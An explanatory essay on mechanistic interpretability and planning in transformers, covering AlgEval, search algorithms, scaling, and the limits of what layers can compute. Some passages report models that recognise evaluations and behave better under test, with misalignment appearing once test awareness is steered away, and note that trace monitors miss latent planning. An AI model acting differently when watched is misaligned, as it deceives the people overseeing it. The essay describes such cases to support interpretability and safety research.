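# Algorithms inside language models: what it would take to understand them, and whether planning is built from learned primitives

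## Algorithms, planning and what happens inside a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes, for every word or word fragment in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. Software picks one of the likely candidates, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Repeating this can produce an essay, a working program or the solution to a puzzle. Engineers choose the network's structure and its training text, but they do not write the method it uses to get from a question to an answer. Training produces that method by adjusting billions of numbers, called weights, until the predictions fit the text. A person can inspect every weight and still not know what procedure the network carries out.

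Mechanistic interpretability research tries to recover such procedures. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compare it to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

Planning, or working out a sequence of steps before taking the first, is a convenient test case because computer science has several exact methods for it. A researcher can therefore predict what each method would look like if a model used it. A model that solves a maze may use one of these methods, combine small reusable operations called algorithmic primitives in a way no textbook describes, or reach the right answer without planning.

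### From text to the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Nearly all current models use the transformer architecture. The computation begins with a lookup table that supplies a vector, a list of numbers, for each token (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*). Each vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers, and Phi-4, a smaller model from Microsoft, has 40.

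Each layer has two blocks. The attention block consists of attention heads (40 per layer in Phi-4), and their job is to move information between tokens. For the token at hand, a head computes a score for that token and for every earlier one, takes a sum of information from their vectors in proportion to the scores, and adds the outcome to the current token's vector. Elhage and colleagues stress that where the information comes from and what information moves are separable matters, governed by different matrices. The feed-forward block then transforms each token's vector on its own, with no access to the others. If x is a token's vector on entering a layer, and one leaves out a rescaling step, the layer computes:

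x_mid = x + attention(x and the vectors of earlier tokens)

x_next = x_mid + feedforward(x_mid)

Both blocks add to the vector without overwriting it. The running total for each token is called the residual stream. It does no processing itself, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that components have no other channel between layers and positions. Because each block's output is added to the stream, experimenters can isolate what one head contributed, subtract it, or replace it.

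After the last layer, a matrix turns the last token's vector into a score for each token in the vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. A forward pass is one run of the input through all the layers, which yields one next token. Activations are the numbers computed during a forward pass and, unlike the weights, they change with every input.

### Two places where a model can compute

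A forward pass has a fixed length, so a chain of dependent steps in Phi-4 cannot run deeper than 40 layers, however hard the question. Information moves only up through the layers at one token and, through attention, from earlier tokens to later ones. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) describes these directions as vertical and horizontal. A head in layer 20 works from what the first 19 layers left at each token. Later layers can affect earlier ones only through the token that the model writes, which joins the input of the next pass.

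A model can thus also compute in the text it writes. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the intermediate text that a model writes before its final answer. Every later forward pass can use the partial results in it, so the total computation can grow with the length of the text. *Position* (Eberle, McGee and colleagues, 2025) proposes a research programme on learned algorithms called AlgEval. It suggests that search could move into the text while the forward pass specialises in other operations.

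A finding about a model's reasoning trace may not hold for its activations, and vice versa. The trace may go through the options one by one, like a textbook search, while the forward pass that produces each word does something quite different. Eberle and colleagues also warn that a trace can be unrelated to the reasoning that led to the answer. Planning that happens in the activations without appearing in the text is called latent planning.

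### Seven rooms

A puzzle from *AlgoTrace* (Lippl, McGee and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these possibilities. Models received lists of connected rooms and had to find the shortest path between two of them, such as from room 114 to room 91. Room 114 leads to 45 and 90, room 45 leads to 167 and 91, and room 90 leads to 49 and 9.

```
            114
          /     \
        45       90
       /  \     /  \
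    167    91  49   9
```

The answer is 114, 45, 91. Only the first move is difficult, because 114 has two exits and nothing about the exits themselves shows which is right. Choosing correctly requires searching two steps ahead, so the puzzle has a lookahead of two. A model that writes a trace can list both branches before picking one, but a model that answers immediately has to choose before it writes "45".

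An algorithm, in the definition that Eberle and colleagues take from Alan Turing and Donald Knuth, is a finite set of rules or operations for turning inputs into outputs. Three standard algorithms solve the puzzle, and with exits in the listed order they proceed like this:

| Algorithm | Rooms in the order of the search | Number of rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 114, 45, 90, 167, 91 | 5 |
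| Depth-first search | 114, 45, 167, 91 | 4 |
| Backward chaining | 91, 45, 114 | 3 |

Breadth-first search visits every room one step from the start before any room two steps away. Depth-first search follows one branch to its end, here the dead end at 167, then backs up to the most recent room with an untried exit. Its list is short partly by luck. If it had chosen 90 first, it would have gone through all seven rooms.

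Backward chaining starts at the goal and finds the room that leads there. Only 45 leads to 91, and only 114 leads to 45, so the search ends there, and reversing the list gives the path. In a tree, every room except the top one has exactly one room leading into it, so the way back never branches. The saving over forward search grows quickly with the size of the tree. Lippl and colleagues used trees of up to 127 rooms, six steps deep. In a tree that size, a forward search may have to visit all 127 rooms, while backward chaining visits seven. They also posed a reverse version, in which the connections point towards the top room and the person starts at the bottom. Every room then has a single exit, so walking forward solves the puzzle.

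All three algorithms return the same path, so a correct answer doesn't show which one produced it. However, they use different intermediate information. Breadth-first search visits room 90 before 91, while backward chaining never visits 90 and reaches 45 before 114. An experimenter can look for such differences in a model's activations, but a transformer processes all the tokens of a prompt in parallel and need not handle rooms one at a time. It could also use path merging, which joins the sets of rooms reachable from different rooms.

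### Right answers by other means

A heuristic is a rule that often gives a good answer but does not guarantee one. A well-known heuristic for the travelling salesperson problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities, is to always go to the nearest unvisited city. On the tree, taking the exit whose number is closest to the goal's would be a poor heuristic, because it picks 90 over 45 and ends in the wrong half.

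Another heuristic that does much better is to find the goal in the list, take the room that leads to it, and write that room between the start and the goal. This is a single step of backward chaining. It solves every seven-room tree in which the start is at the top and the goal is at the bottom, because only one room lies between them, but it fails if the tree is one step deeper. Even consistent success on seven-room trees therefore doesn't show whether a model is using this shortcut or the full algorithm.

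A model may also have memorised the answer to a particular prompt during training. Lippl and colleagues made this unlikely for the room puzzles by drawing room numbers at random from 1 to 200 and shuffling the order of the connections.

Amortised inference lies between memory and fresh search. The model reuses the results of earlier inference instead of solving each problem from scratch. Eberle and colleagues describe this as compressing frequently used routines into a single learned function. A network trained on many trees might work out the next room almost directly from the list of connections and the goal, because what it learned in training replaces the search. Unlike memory, such a function can handle new trees, but it may fail on trees unlike those in training. Lippl and colleagues acknowledge that the models they studied may work this way, drawing on similar problems in the training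 data.

The boundaries between these categories are blurry. A lookup table also meets the definition of an algorithm and, strictly speaking, so does any forward pass. Asking which algorithm a model uses is therefore informative only if the answer specifies intermediate steps and lets us predict what the model will do on new inputs.

The usual vocabulary for this kind of question comes from David Marr, a British cognitive scientist who worked on vision in the 1970s. Marr distinguished what a system computes, the steps it follows and the hardware that carries them out, and he illustrated these levels with a cash register. The register computes sums. It might do so by the school method of writing the amounts in Arabic numerals, adding the last digits first and carrying when the sum exceeds nine. The hardware might be metal wheels or electronic circuits. The same steps can run on either kind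 of hardware, and registers that follow different steps can still always agree on the total.

Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, still counted four levels, treating mechanisms and hardware as separate, and held that the choice of algorithm depends on both the problem and the available mechanisms. This applies well to transformers, because the methods that suit their parallel layers differ from those that suit a processor executing one instruction at a time. In the seven-room example, finding the shortest path belongs to the top level, backward chaining or breadth-first search to the middle level, and particular attention heads and weights to the lowest. Benchmark scores measure performance only at the top level.

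### Reading, replacing and adding

Researchers have three basic ways of studying the middle level from activations. The least invasive is to read them with a probe. The researcher runs the model on many prompts, records the activations at some layer, and trains a simple classifier to predict a property of the prompt from them, such as whether room 45 lies on the path to the goal. If the classifier succeeds on fresh prompts, the activations contain that information in some form. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, point out that this is a correlation, and that the model may not use the information in its prediction. The probe may also have learned to solve the task itself. If the activations encode the list of connections, a powerful enough classifier could work out the path from that list. One check is to train the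 same probe on randomised labels and see how well it does.

In activation patching, a researcher saves an activation from a run on one prompt, puts it in the same place during a run on another, and lets the rest of the pass proceed. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, replacing one feed-forward output this way changes the prediction from "Italy" to "France". For the tree, two prompts could differ only in the goal, 91 in one and 49 in the other. If a vector from the second run, placed in the first, changes the opening move from 45 to 90, the move depends on something in that vector. The test can also start from a corrupted prompt. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) counts a layer as causally important if its activations from an intact prompt restore the original output.

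The vector that changed the move could hold the goal, the choice of branch or the entire path, because the swap from 91 to 49 changes all three. *A Mechanistic Lens on Semantic Conflicts* (2026) cites earlier findings that patching results vary with the prompts, the patch size and the output measure. A patch that has no effect is also ambiguous, because later components sometimes compensate for the change.

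Steering adds to activations, by the formula

new activation = old activation + strength × vector

The vector usually comes from the difference between activations under two contrasting conditions, such as cheerful and gloomy text. Ferrando and colleagues report that subtracting a sentiment direction is enough to make a model write text of the opposite sentiment. Lippl and colleagues apply the same formula to steps of reasoning. With a vector for choosing the nearest city, a positive strength should make the model take that step more often, and a negative strength less often. Strong enough steering may, however, cause behaviour that the model would not have shown unaided, so steering is better evidence of what a vector can cause than of what produced the model's original answer.

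### Three claims about primitives

Lippl and colleagues conclude that one can understand language models' reasoning as a walk through algorithmic primitives in activation space. This conclusion combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that researchers can identify primitives, meaning that some recurring pattern of activations corresponds to an operation such as "find the room that leads to this one". Probes and other observations can support this claim, but much of it depends on what counts as a primitive. Eberle and colleagues break known algorithms down into the elements they require. Lippl and colleagues instead start from minimal operations observed in a model's reasoning, and suggest choosing a level of detail at which an experimenter can induce the operation.

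The claim that primitives cause behaviour needs separate evidence from an intervention such as patching or steering, because a pattern may accompany an operation without contributing to it.

The hardest claim to establish is that combinations of primitives suffice to explain planning. A researcher would have to use the primitives and their order to predict which room a model picks on new trees, including its mistakes, and show that little else in the model affects the choice. The operation "find the room that leads to this one" occurs once in the one-step shortcut and repeatedly in backward chaining. A researcher could locate this operation and change the model's answers by steering with it, but still not know which of the two procedures the model follows, or what in the model determines when to repeat the step and when to stop.

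## The argument for studying the algorithms that models learn

Predicting a model's choices on new trees from its primitives would take a lot of work for a toy problem. Eberle and colleagues made the fullest case for doing such work when they presented AlgEval at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2025. In their position paper, which includes a small case study, they argue that the machine learning community should shift its focus from performance to the algorithms behind it.

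### Performance, cost and scattered findings

Eberle and colleagues start from the gap between how well language models perform and how well researchers can explain them. Companies have improved the models mainly by using more data, more weights and more computing power, and this has worked without anyone knowing how the models solve problems. Interpretability researchers have often worked on small models such as GPT-2 small, or on toy networks, so the gap between the models people use and the models researchers can explain has widened.

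They also argue that scaling without understanding is unsustainable, partly because it harms the environment. Good training data is limited, computing bills are rising, and further scaling brings diminishing returns. Brains show that far more efficient learning is possible.

In their view, existing interpretability research does not close the gap because its findings are fragments. One well-known study explains how GPT-2 small completes a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". Some attention heads detect the repeated name, others suppress attention to it, and others copy the remaining name, "Mary", to the output. Other researchers found that small networks do clock arithmetic by placing numbers on a circle and using trigonometry. Each result is detailed, but no theory connects them or predicts which parts a model would reuse on a new task.

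Eberle and colleagues propose treating primitives as a vocabulary and their composition as a grammar. A modest catalogue of primitives might then explain a vast number of behaviours, just as a finite vocabulary can produce a vast number of sentences. The argument depends on models reusing the same operations across tasks, because if each task has its own machinery, the catalogue grows as long as the list of tasks and explains little. They acknowledge that the evidence is mixed. Some studies find compositional mechanisms in models, others find persistent failures on tasks that need them, and it is unclear whether training on next-token prediction produces them.

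The size of a vocabulary item is also an open question. The proposed candidates range from copying a token to entire learning procedures, such as temporal difference learning, which improves a prediction by comparing it with a later one. Further research is needed to determine whether the larger candidates are primitives, combinations of smaller ones, or both.

### What AlgEval asks for

An algorithmic understanding of generative AI should, according to Eberle and colleagues, answer seven questions:

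- Which algorithms can models learn, and how does this depend on model size, training data, fine-tuning and examples in the prompt?
- Can anyone prove guarantees about these abilities?
- How can engineers build systems of several models that carry out a specific algorithm?
- How can they set algorithmic objectives for training and fine-tuning?
- How can researchers create a repository of algorithmic abilities?
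- How can they study the way a model selects and combines components to solve a task?
- How can engineers design architectures that guarantee specific algorithmic abilities?

Only some of these questions are about explaining existing models. The ones about objectives and architectures are engineering questions, and a good answer to them doesn't have to explain what any current model does.

The working method has five steps. Applied to the room puzzle, they might look like this:

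| Step | Possible use on the room puzzle |
|---|---|
| Build a library of primitives | Add "find the room that leads to this one" |
| Collect simple tasks that need them | Ask only which room leads to 91 |
| Build a library of mechanisms that implement them | Look for attention heads that locate 91 in the list and copy the room before it |
| Analyse composition | Check whether the model applies the operation again to its own result, room 45 |
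| Ablate, or disable, components | Switch the heads off and see whether the model loses its way |

Primitives and mechanisms have separate libraries because several mechanisms may implement the same primitive. Entries can come from the theory of algorithms or from observation, and researchers add each new discovery to the libraries. The composition step matters most for planning but is the least specified. Eberle and colleagues suggest several starting points, including graph methods and measures of algorithmic complexity, but they give no standard procedure for telling whether a model applies an operation once or repeatedly.

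They also list standards for evaluating algorithms. Fidelity means that inputs and outputs match consistently, optimality means preferring the most efficient solution, and minimality means preferring lower complexity. An algorithm should also be expressive enough for people to understand clearly and fast enough to run at scale.

These standards are better suited to choosing an algorithm to build into a system than to deciding which algorithm a trained model already uses. Breadth-first search and backward chaining tie on fidelity, but backward chaining does better on optimality and minimality, so a researcher applying all three would choose it even if the model searched forwards. A true description of a model may have to include a wasteful procedure or a heuristic that fails on deep trees. To identify the procedure a model uses, a researcher has to analyse composition and run ablations.

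### Has scaling stopped paying?

Later evidence on the claim of diminishing returns is mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each curve predicted later data. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. Two straight lines described the data best, one for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which learn to write long reasoning traces before they answer. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then a trend two to three times as steep. A separate analysis, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that the best score on its combined index began rising 90% faster in April 2024.

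The gains may be narrower than they appear. All three accelerating measures rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer and training can reward success automatically. The fourth measure, based on unusual machine learning tasks with five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, although Epoch AI had only about a year of data on it from before reasoning models appeared.

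The kind of scaling changed. Pretraining, the first stage of training, teaches a model to predict text, and its loss measures how badly the model does this. Reinforcement learning then rewards the model for successful outputs. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve and observed that large-scale reinforcement learning had brought large gains in capability with almost no change in loss. According to Kaplan's figures, as given in Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better pretraining result than o3, a reasoning model, but scored 137 to o3's 149. Test configurations differed, so small gaps between scores mean little.

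Eberle and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They cited evidence that extra computation while answering can help more than extra weights, with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 as examples. The best evidence for their premise is that large companies did pause the growth of pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* attributes the pause partly to reasoning training, which for a time offered comparable gains at a tiny fraction of the cost. It quotes Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, who expected pretraining to resume once reasoning had caught up "to log-linear returns".

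Both sides can cite the same chart because returns are log-linear. Suppose that capability rises by one point whenever computing power grows tenfold. Going from 1 unit of computing power to 10 takes 9 extra units, the next point takes 90, and the one after that takes 900. The trend is a straight line on a logarithmic axis, and it also shows diminishing returns. Progress continues as long as someone pays for the next tenfold increase or finds a way to get more from each unit.

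More recent data also count against the idea that pretraining had stalled. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates that OpenAI's loss has fallen four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than between 2022 and 2025, according to Radar Digital. Measured capability did not speed up as much, and researchers disagree about why. Some kinds of scaling therefore have diminishing returns at some times, but this does not show that progress requires understanding learned algorithms, because the progress of 2025 and 2026 came largely without that understanding.

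### Two meanings of algorithmic progress

Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and credits rapid algorithmic progress. This isn't support for AlgEval, because "algorithmic" here refers to methods that engineers write and apply when building or training a model, while AlgEval is about the procedures that training produces inside the model. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines software progress as a reduction in the compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. Its examples are rotary embeddings, a way of encoding the positions of tokens, and the filtering of training data.

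Researchers can improve how models are built and trained without understanding the algorithms that the models learn. The largest example is the replacement of LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time, by transformers in 2017 and 2018. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who estimate that the switch was equivalent to a sixfold increase in compute for training runs of about 10^15 operations. At 10^17 operations it was equivalent to a 28-fold increase, and extrapolating to the compute used for the original transformer gives 91-fold. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, notes that many innovations also help more at larger scales, and have small or even negative benefits in small training runs. Crediting algorithms rather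 than compute is therefore partly an accounting choice, since some of the algorithms would have helped little without the compute.

It is harder to establish whether any efficiency gain has yet come from knowing a model's internal algorithm, but the published lists of gains contain no clear case. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* puts the transformer first and adds a 2022 correction to the rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. A reply in the same debate, *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, lists many newer methods used in the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K2. In one, each layer contains 256 specialised subnetworks but uses only eight for a given token, plus one that all tokens share. Others compress the stored information that attention needs, train the model to predict several tokens at once, or stabilise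 the updates to the weights. All of these change the architecture or the training method, and none requires knowing whether the finished model searches forwards or backwards.

The lists are limited as evidence because companies keep many methods secret and a list of changes does not record what gave engineers the idea. Still, Eberle and colleagues offer no worked example either. They suggest that training towards algorithmic objectives could reduce the number of examples a model needs, that reusing verified components could improve generalisation, and that better-designed multi-agent systems could need fewer attempts per task. These hypotheses are reasonable, and the efficiency argument for AlgEval so far depends on them.

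Researchers in the neighbouring field of neural algorithmic reasoning start with a known algorithm and build its structure into a network, which could help to answer the question about architectures with guaranteed abilities. But an ordinary program already runs breadth-first search quickly and without errors. A position paper for ICML 2026, *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Must Explain When Neuralization Adds Value*, asks when turning an algorithm into a network is justified, and calls for comparisons with rival methods and for evidence of practical value beyond synthetic tasks. AlgEval's engineering proposals need the same kind of justification, because a team that had identified the search procedure in a model would still have to show that improving it works better than giving the problem to a conventional program.

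### Starting from components or from behaviour

Even someone who wants to understand models, and not only to improve them, may doubt that research should start with hypotheses about algorithms. Much circuit research works from the bottom up, with researchers studying what the components do and building an explanation from what they find. This helps when nobody has proposed the right explanation in advance. In their own case study of path-finding, Eberle and colleagues compared two Llama models with breadth-first and depth-first search, and neither algorithm matched.

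Recent work further supports the bottom-up approach, with useful results that didn't require a theory of the model's overall procedure. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, studied individual neurons, the units of the feed-forward block that each add a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream. They chose neurons based on the text that activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered models about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours that researchers had hidden in a model.

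Eberle and colleagues reply, following the cognitive scientist Samuel Gershman, that nobody interprets data with an "innocent eye". A researcher who records attention between rooms has already guessed that the model uses attention to search. The reply is fair, but it doesn't show that the guess must be a textbook algorithm. The two camps also disagree less than their slogans suggest, because AlgEval accepts primitives found by observation and combines hypotheses with bottom-up tests. A catalogue of neurons might include one for the goal and another for dead ends, but it wouldn't show the order in which the model considers the rooms.

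AI systems might do the interpreting themselves. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the most developed example, a natural language autoencoder built from two copies of the model under study. One copy turns an activation vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Training rewards accurate rebuilding, so the description has to carry information about the activation. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. AI agents with access to these descriptions also did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model.

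In 2025 Eberle and colleagues objected that designing rigorous tests of algorithms probably needs reasoning skills that models then lacked. That objection has weakened as models have improved. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) describes the model abilities relevant to AI research as growing fast and becoming harder to measure. A better objection is that the descriptions of activations may be wrong. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues state that the training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, and they used independent methods to check their cases. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critical forum post, adds that a reader cannot trace which part of an activation produced a description, and that descriptions may include invented thoughts. Even an accurate description would cover only one state at one moment,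 which may not be enough to identify the algorithm. For example, "The goal is room 91 and the next room is 45" is consistent with backward chaining, forward search and a memorised answer.

Another option is to study models' behaviour before looking inside them. In *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2025), Ari Holtzman and colleagues point out that benchmarks measure whether models complete tasks, but not which behaviours let them do so. They propose sorting behaviour into categories that explain performance across tasks, then using those categories to guide mechanistic work. Their strongest argument is that a search for mechanisms can go wrong if nobody has established what the mechanisms are supposed to explain. Behavioural tests can also rule out hypotheses with little effort. For example, testing a model on deeper trees can expose the one-step shortcut without access to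 the model's activations.

However, behavioural tests cannot distinguish two procedures that succeed and fail on the same inputs. Psychologists can use differences in speed to help tell such procedures apart in people, but these are of little use within a forward pass, whose length is fixed. A researcher then has to look at the intermediate steps, so behavioural research is better seen as a first stage of algorithmic research than as a substitute for it.

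### The pragmatic objection

The most serious challenge comes from interpretability researchers who have reduced their ambitions. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published in December 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team said it had turned away from complete reverse-engineering. One obstacle it listed is that networks pack many features into the same activations. Another is that when an experimenter removes one component, others compensate. Models also increasingly use long reasoning traces and external tools, a process much more complicated than a single forward pass. The team now judges its work by proxy tasks, which are measurable problems on current models that stand in for a larger safety goal.

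Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed no misaligned behaviour on tests where earlier models had, but had also become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers subtracted a steering vector for test recognition, taken from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. The researchers understood little about how the model recognised tests, but their simple vector worked better than the sparse autoencoders the field had spent years on. Sparse autoencoders are trained networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025), who leads the DeepMind team, recalls learning little from the first half of 2024, which the team spent improving such autoencoders by technical measures. Tests on concrete tasks then showed that the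 autoencoders were good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses but did worse than probes and steering vectors when the researcher already knew which concept to look for.

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar move. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that the team used to aim to fully understand models' mechanisms and now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that reading a model's reasoning trace may become a less reliable way to catch problems, since Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. This also supports part of the case for AlgEval, because a monitor that reads only the trace would miss latent planning.

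*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that the two goals conflict. If interpretability methods have to beat simpler methods on a metric, the work that survives will be the work that does so, whether or not it produces understanding. The Sonnet case shows why this could matter. The DeepMind team itself says a core difficulty of such work is checking that a change in behaviour comes from suppressed awareness of the test and not from a side effect of the intervention. Telling these apart requires some account of what the vector does, though that account can be much less than a complete reverse-engineering.

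The pragmatists allow for such accounts. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a proxy task can be a falsifiable prediction drawn from a hypothesis about a model, such as a minimal change to the prompt that will alter its behaviour. AlgEval could produce such predictions before its libraries are complete. On the room puzzle, a proposed algorithm should predict the depth at which the model begins to fail and which wrong room it will choose there. A steering vector that only raises the success rate would count as practical progress, but it wouldn't predict these failures.

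## Theory: which search procedures a transformer can carry out and learn

The depth at which a model begins to fail on the room puzzle depends partly on what its layers can compute. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that weights implementing a search algorithm exist, or that none do. Showing that training would find those weights takes a separate proof, which holds only for a particular kind of training. Neither proof shows that a given model, such as Phi-4, uses the algorithm, because that depends on the weights it actually learned.

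### Programs that fit the architecture

To make existence proofs easier, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021), in *Thinking Like Transformers*, designed RASP, a programming language whose operations match those of a transformer. A RASP program works on whole sequences, with one value for each token. Elementwise operations change each value separately, as a feed-forward block does. The operation `select` compares pairs of positions and marks where each position should read from, like an attention pattern. Then `aggregate` averages the values at the marked positions. This program reverses its input:

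```
flip = select(indices, length - indices - 1, ==)
reverse = aggregate(flip, tokens)
```

For the input "hey", `indices` is 0, 1, 2 and `length - indices - 1` is 2, 1, 0. The first position therefore reads from the last, the middle from itself, and the last from the first, which gives "yeh". Computing the length takes a separate attention head, so the program needs two layers with one head each.

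RASP has no loops that run until a condition holds, because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers. A program for backward chaining would need a separate copy of the step "find the room that leads to this one" for every level of the tree, each in a later layer than the last.

The compiler in *Tracr* (2023) turns RASP programs into transformer weights, which gives researchers models whose algorithm they know in advance. A trained model may learn a different algorithm. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the size that each of their RASP programs called for. On reversal, the second-layer head matched the program, but the first-layer head learned a different way to compute the input's length. The sorting program needs two layers, but models with one layer averaged 99% accuracy. They apparently exploited the small alphabet by counting how often each symbol occurred, which is enough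 to write out the sorted list.

Later variants of RASP are closer to language models. In one of them, RASP-L, each position by default reads only from itself and earlier positions. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) uses RASP-L to study how well models handle inputs longer than those in training. A common conjecture is that models generalise to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program.

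In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models contain short programs. They rewrote small trained transformers as programs in another variant of RASP, then deleted every part whose removal hardly changed the output. They counted a program as a success if it gave the model's answers on at least 90% of inputs. For a four-layer model that finds the most frequent character in a string, this reduced more than 16 million lines to three. The method worked for all eight algorithmic tasks on which models generalised to longer inputs, and for 9 of 14 formal languages (sets of strings defined by rules). It failed for the three tasks and three languages on which models did not generalise. Some trained transformers therefore do run short programs, but Huang and colleagues had to analyse the models' weights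 to establish this. Each model had learned a single task, and they leave language models to future work.

### Layers and written steps

The simplest search problem is graph connectivity, deciding whether any path leads from one node of a graph to another. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), essentially all known results place transformers that answer immediately, without a reasoning trace, inside a class of problems called TC⁰. These are the problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve with majority-vote gates and a size that grows at most polynomially with the input. Under standard conjectures, connectivity is outside TC⁰, so no fixed number of layers is enough for such a transformer to solve it on graphs of every size.

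The number of layers needed grows slowly, however. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove this with path merging. Let B_r(i, j) mean that a path of at most 2^r steps leads from node i to node j. Then:

B_(r+1)(i, j) is true exactly when B_r(i, m) and B_r(m, j) are both true for some node m

Each round doubles the distance covered, so a graph of n nodes needs about log₂ n rounds. The construction uses two layers per round plus 18 other layers. By this formula, a model with 32 layers could handle a graph of 128 nodes, and Phi-4's 40 layers would be enough for 2,048.

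This doesn't mean that Phi-4 can solve connectivity for 2,048 rooms, or even for 127. For n rooms, the construction gives the model n³ blank tokens as working space, which is over two million when n is 127. It also lets some heads read later tokens, which heads in a language model cannot do.

*Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2024) reaches a similar depth by comparing layers to rounds of communication among many computers with small memories. If no two connected nodes are more than D steps apart, on the order of log D layers are enough. The paper also shows that models of limited width can't do much better if a well-known conjecture is true, namely that computers with small memories need about log N rounds to tell one ring of N nodes from two rings of N/2 nodes. *Understanding Transformer Reasoning Capabilities via Graph Algorithms* (2024)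 shows that, under the same conjecture, a shallower model would need either vectors whose width grows in proportion to the graph's size or a number of blank tokens that grows faster than any polynomial in that size.

How much a reasoning trace adds depends on its length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that for an input of length n, a trace of order log n steps adds little and, under standard conjectures, still does not let a transformer solve connectivity on directed graphs. If the number of steps grows in proportion to n, a transformer can simulate any finite automaton, a machine that moves between a fixed set of states as it reads its input. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that with polynomially many steps, a transformer of fixed depth can compute anything a polynomial-size circuit can.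 One layer therefore adds more power than one written step, but a trained model can write more steps and cannot add layers.

### Depth-first search in two layers

In *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, Ma and Sojoudi (2026) ask how few layers a transformer needs for depth-first search if it writes down every node it visits, including dead ends. The prompt lists the connections of a directed graph, each as a source token, a target token and a marker, and then gives the goal and the start. Backtracking counts as a move, so the model also writes down each node it returns to.

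A layer's representation size is the number of heads × the width of the vectors × the bits of precision. This is roughly the amount of information that one attention layer can bring to one token, and it differs from the number of weights and from the running time. On dense graphs, where N nodes have on the order of N² connections, a one-layer transformer needs a representation size of order N². With two layers, order N log N is enough. For 1,000 nodes, leaving out constant factors, these sizes are a million for one layer and about ten thousand for two.

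The search is difficult for one layer because the prompt splits each connection between two tokens. If the search is in room 45, a head can locate the token "45" in the list, but the connected room is in the next token, "91", whose vector does not yet record what came before it.

The proof turns this into a communication game. Alice holds M bits and Bob needs one of them, but Alice must send a single message without knowing which, so the message must contain on the order of M bits. In the matching graph, Alice's bits determine where M connections end, and Bob's choice determines which of them starts at the current node. If a one-layer model always found the right exit, the information its heads collect from Alice's tokens would be enough for Bob to recover his bit. The representation size must therefore be on the order of M. This bound is much weaker for sparse graphs. A tree of 127 rooms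 has only 126 connections, so the theorem does not rule out a compact one-layer solution to the room puzzle.

In the two-layer construction, the first layer copies the identity of the preceding token into each token's vector. The token "91" then carries the whole connection from 45 to 91, and each room in the trace carries the room before it. The second layer has two heads:

- The forward head finds the connections that leave the current room. It adds points to the rooms at their ends and subtracts points from every room already in the trace.
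- The backtracking head reads the moves into and out of the current room. Each completed trip to a dead end and back cancels out, so only the room from which the search first arrived keeps any points.

The forward head gives more points, for example 2 against 1, so the model backtracks only when no new exit is left. With these values, part of a search of the seven-room tree looks like this:

| Trace so far | Points from the forward head | Points from the backtracking head | Next room |
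|---|---|---|---|
| 114, 45 | 167: 2, 91: 2 | 114: 1 | 167 or 91 |
| 114, 45, 167 | none | 45: 1 | 45 |
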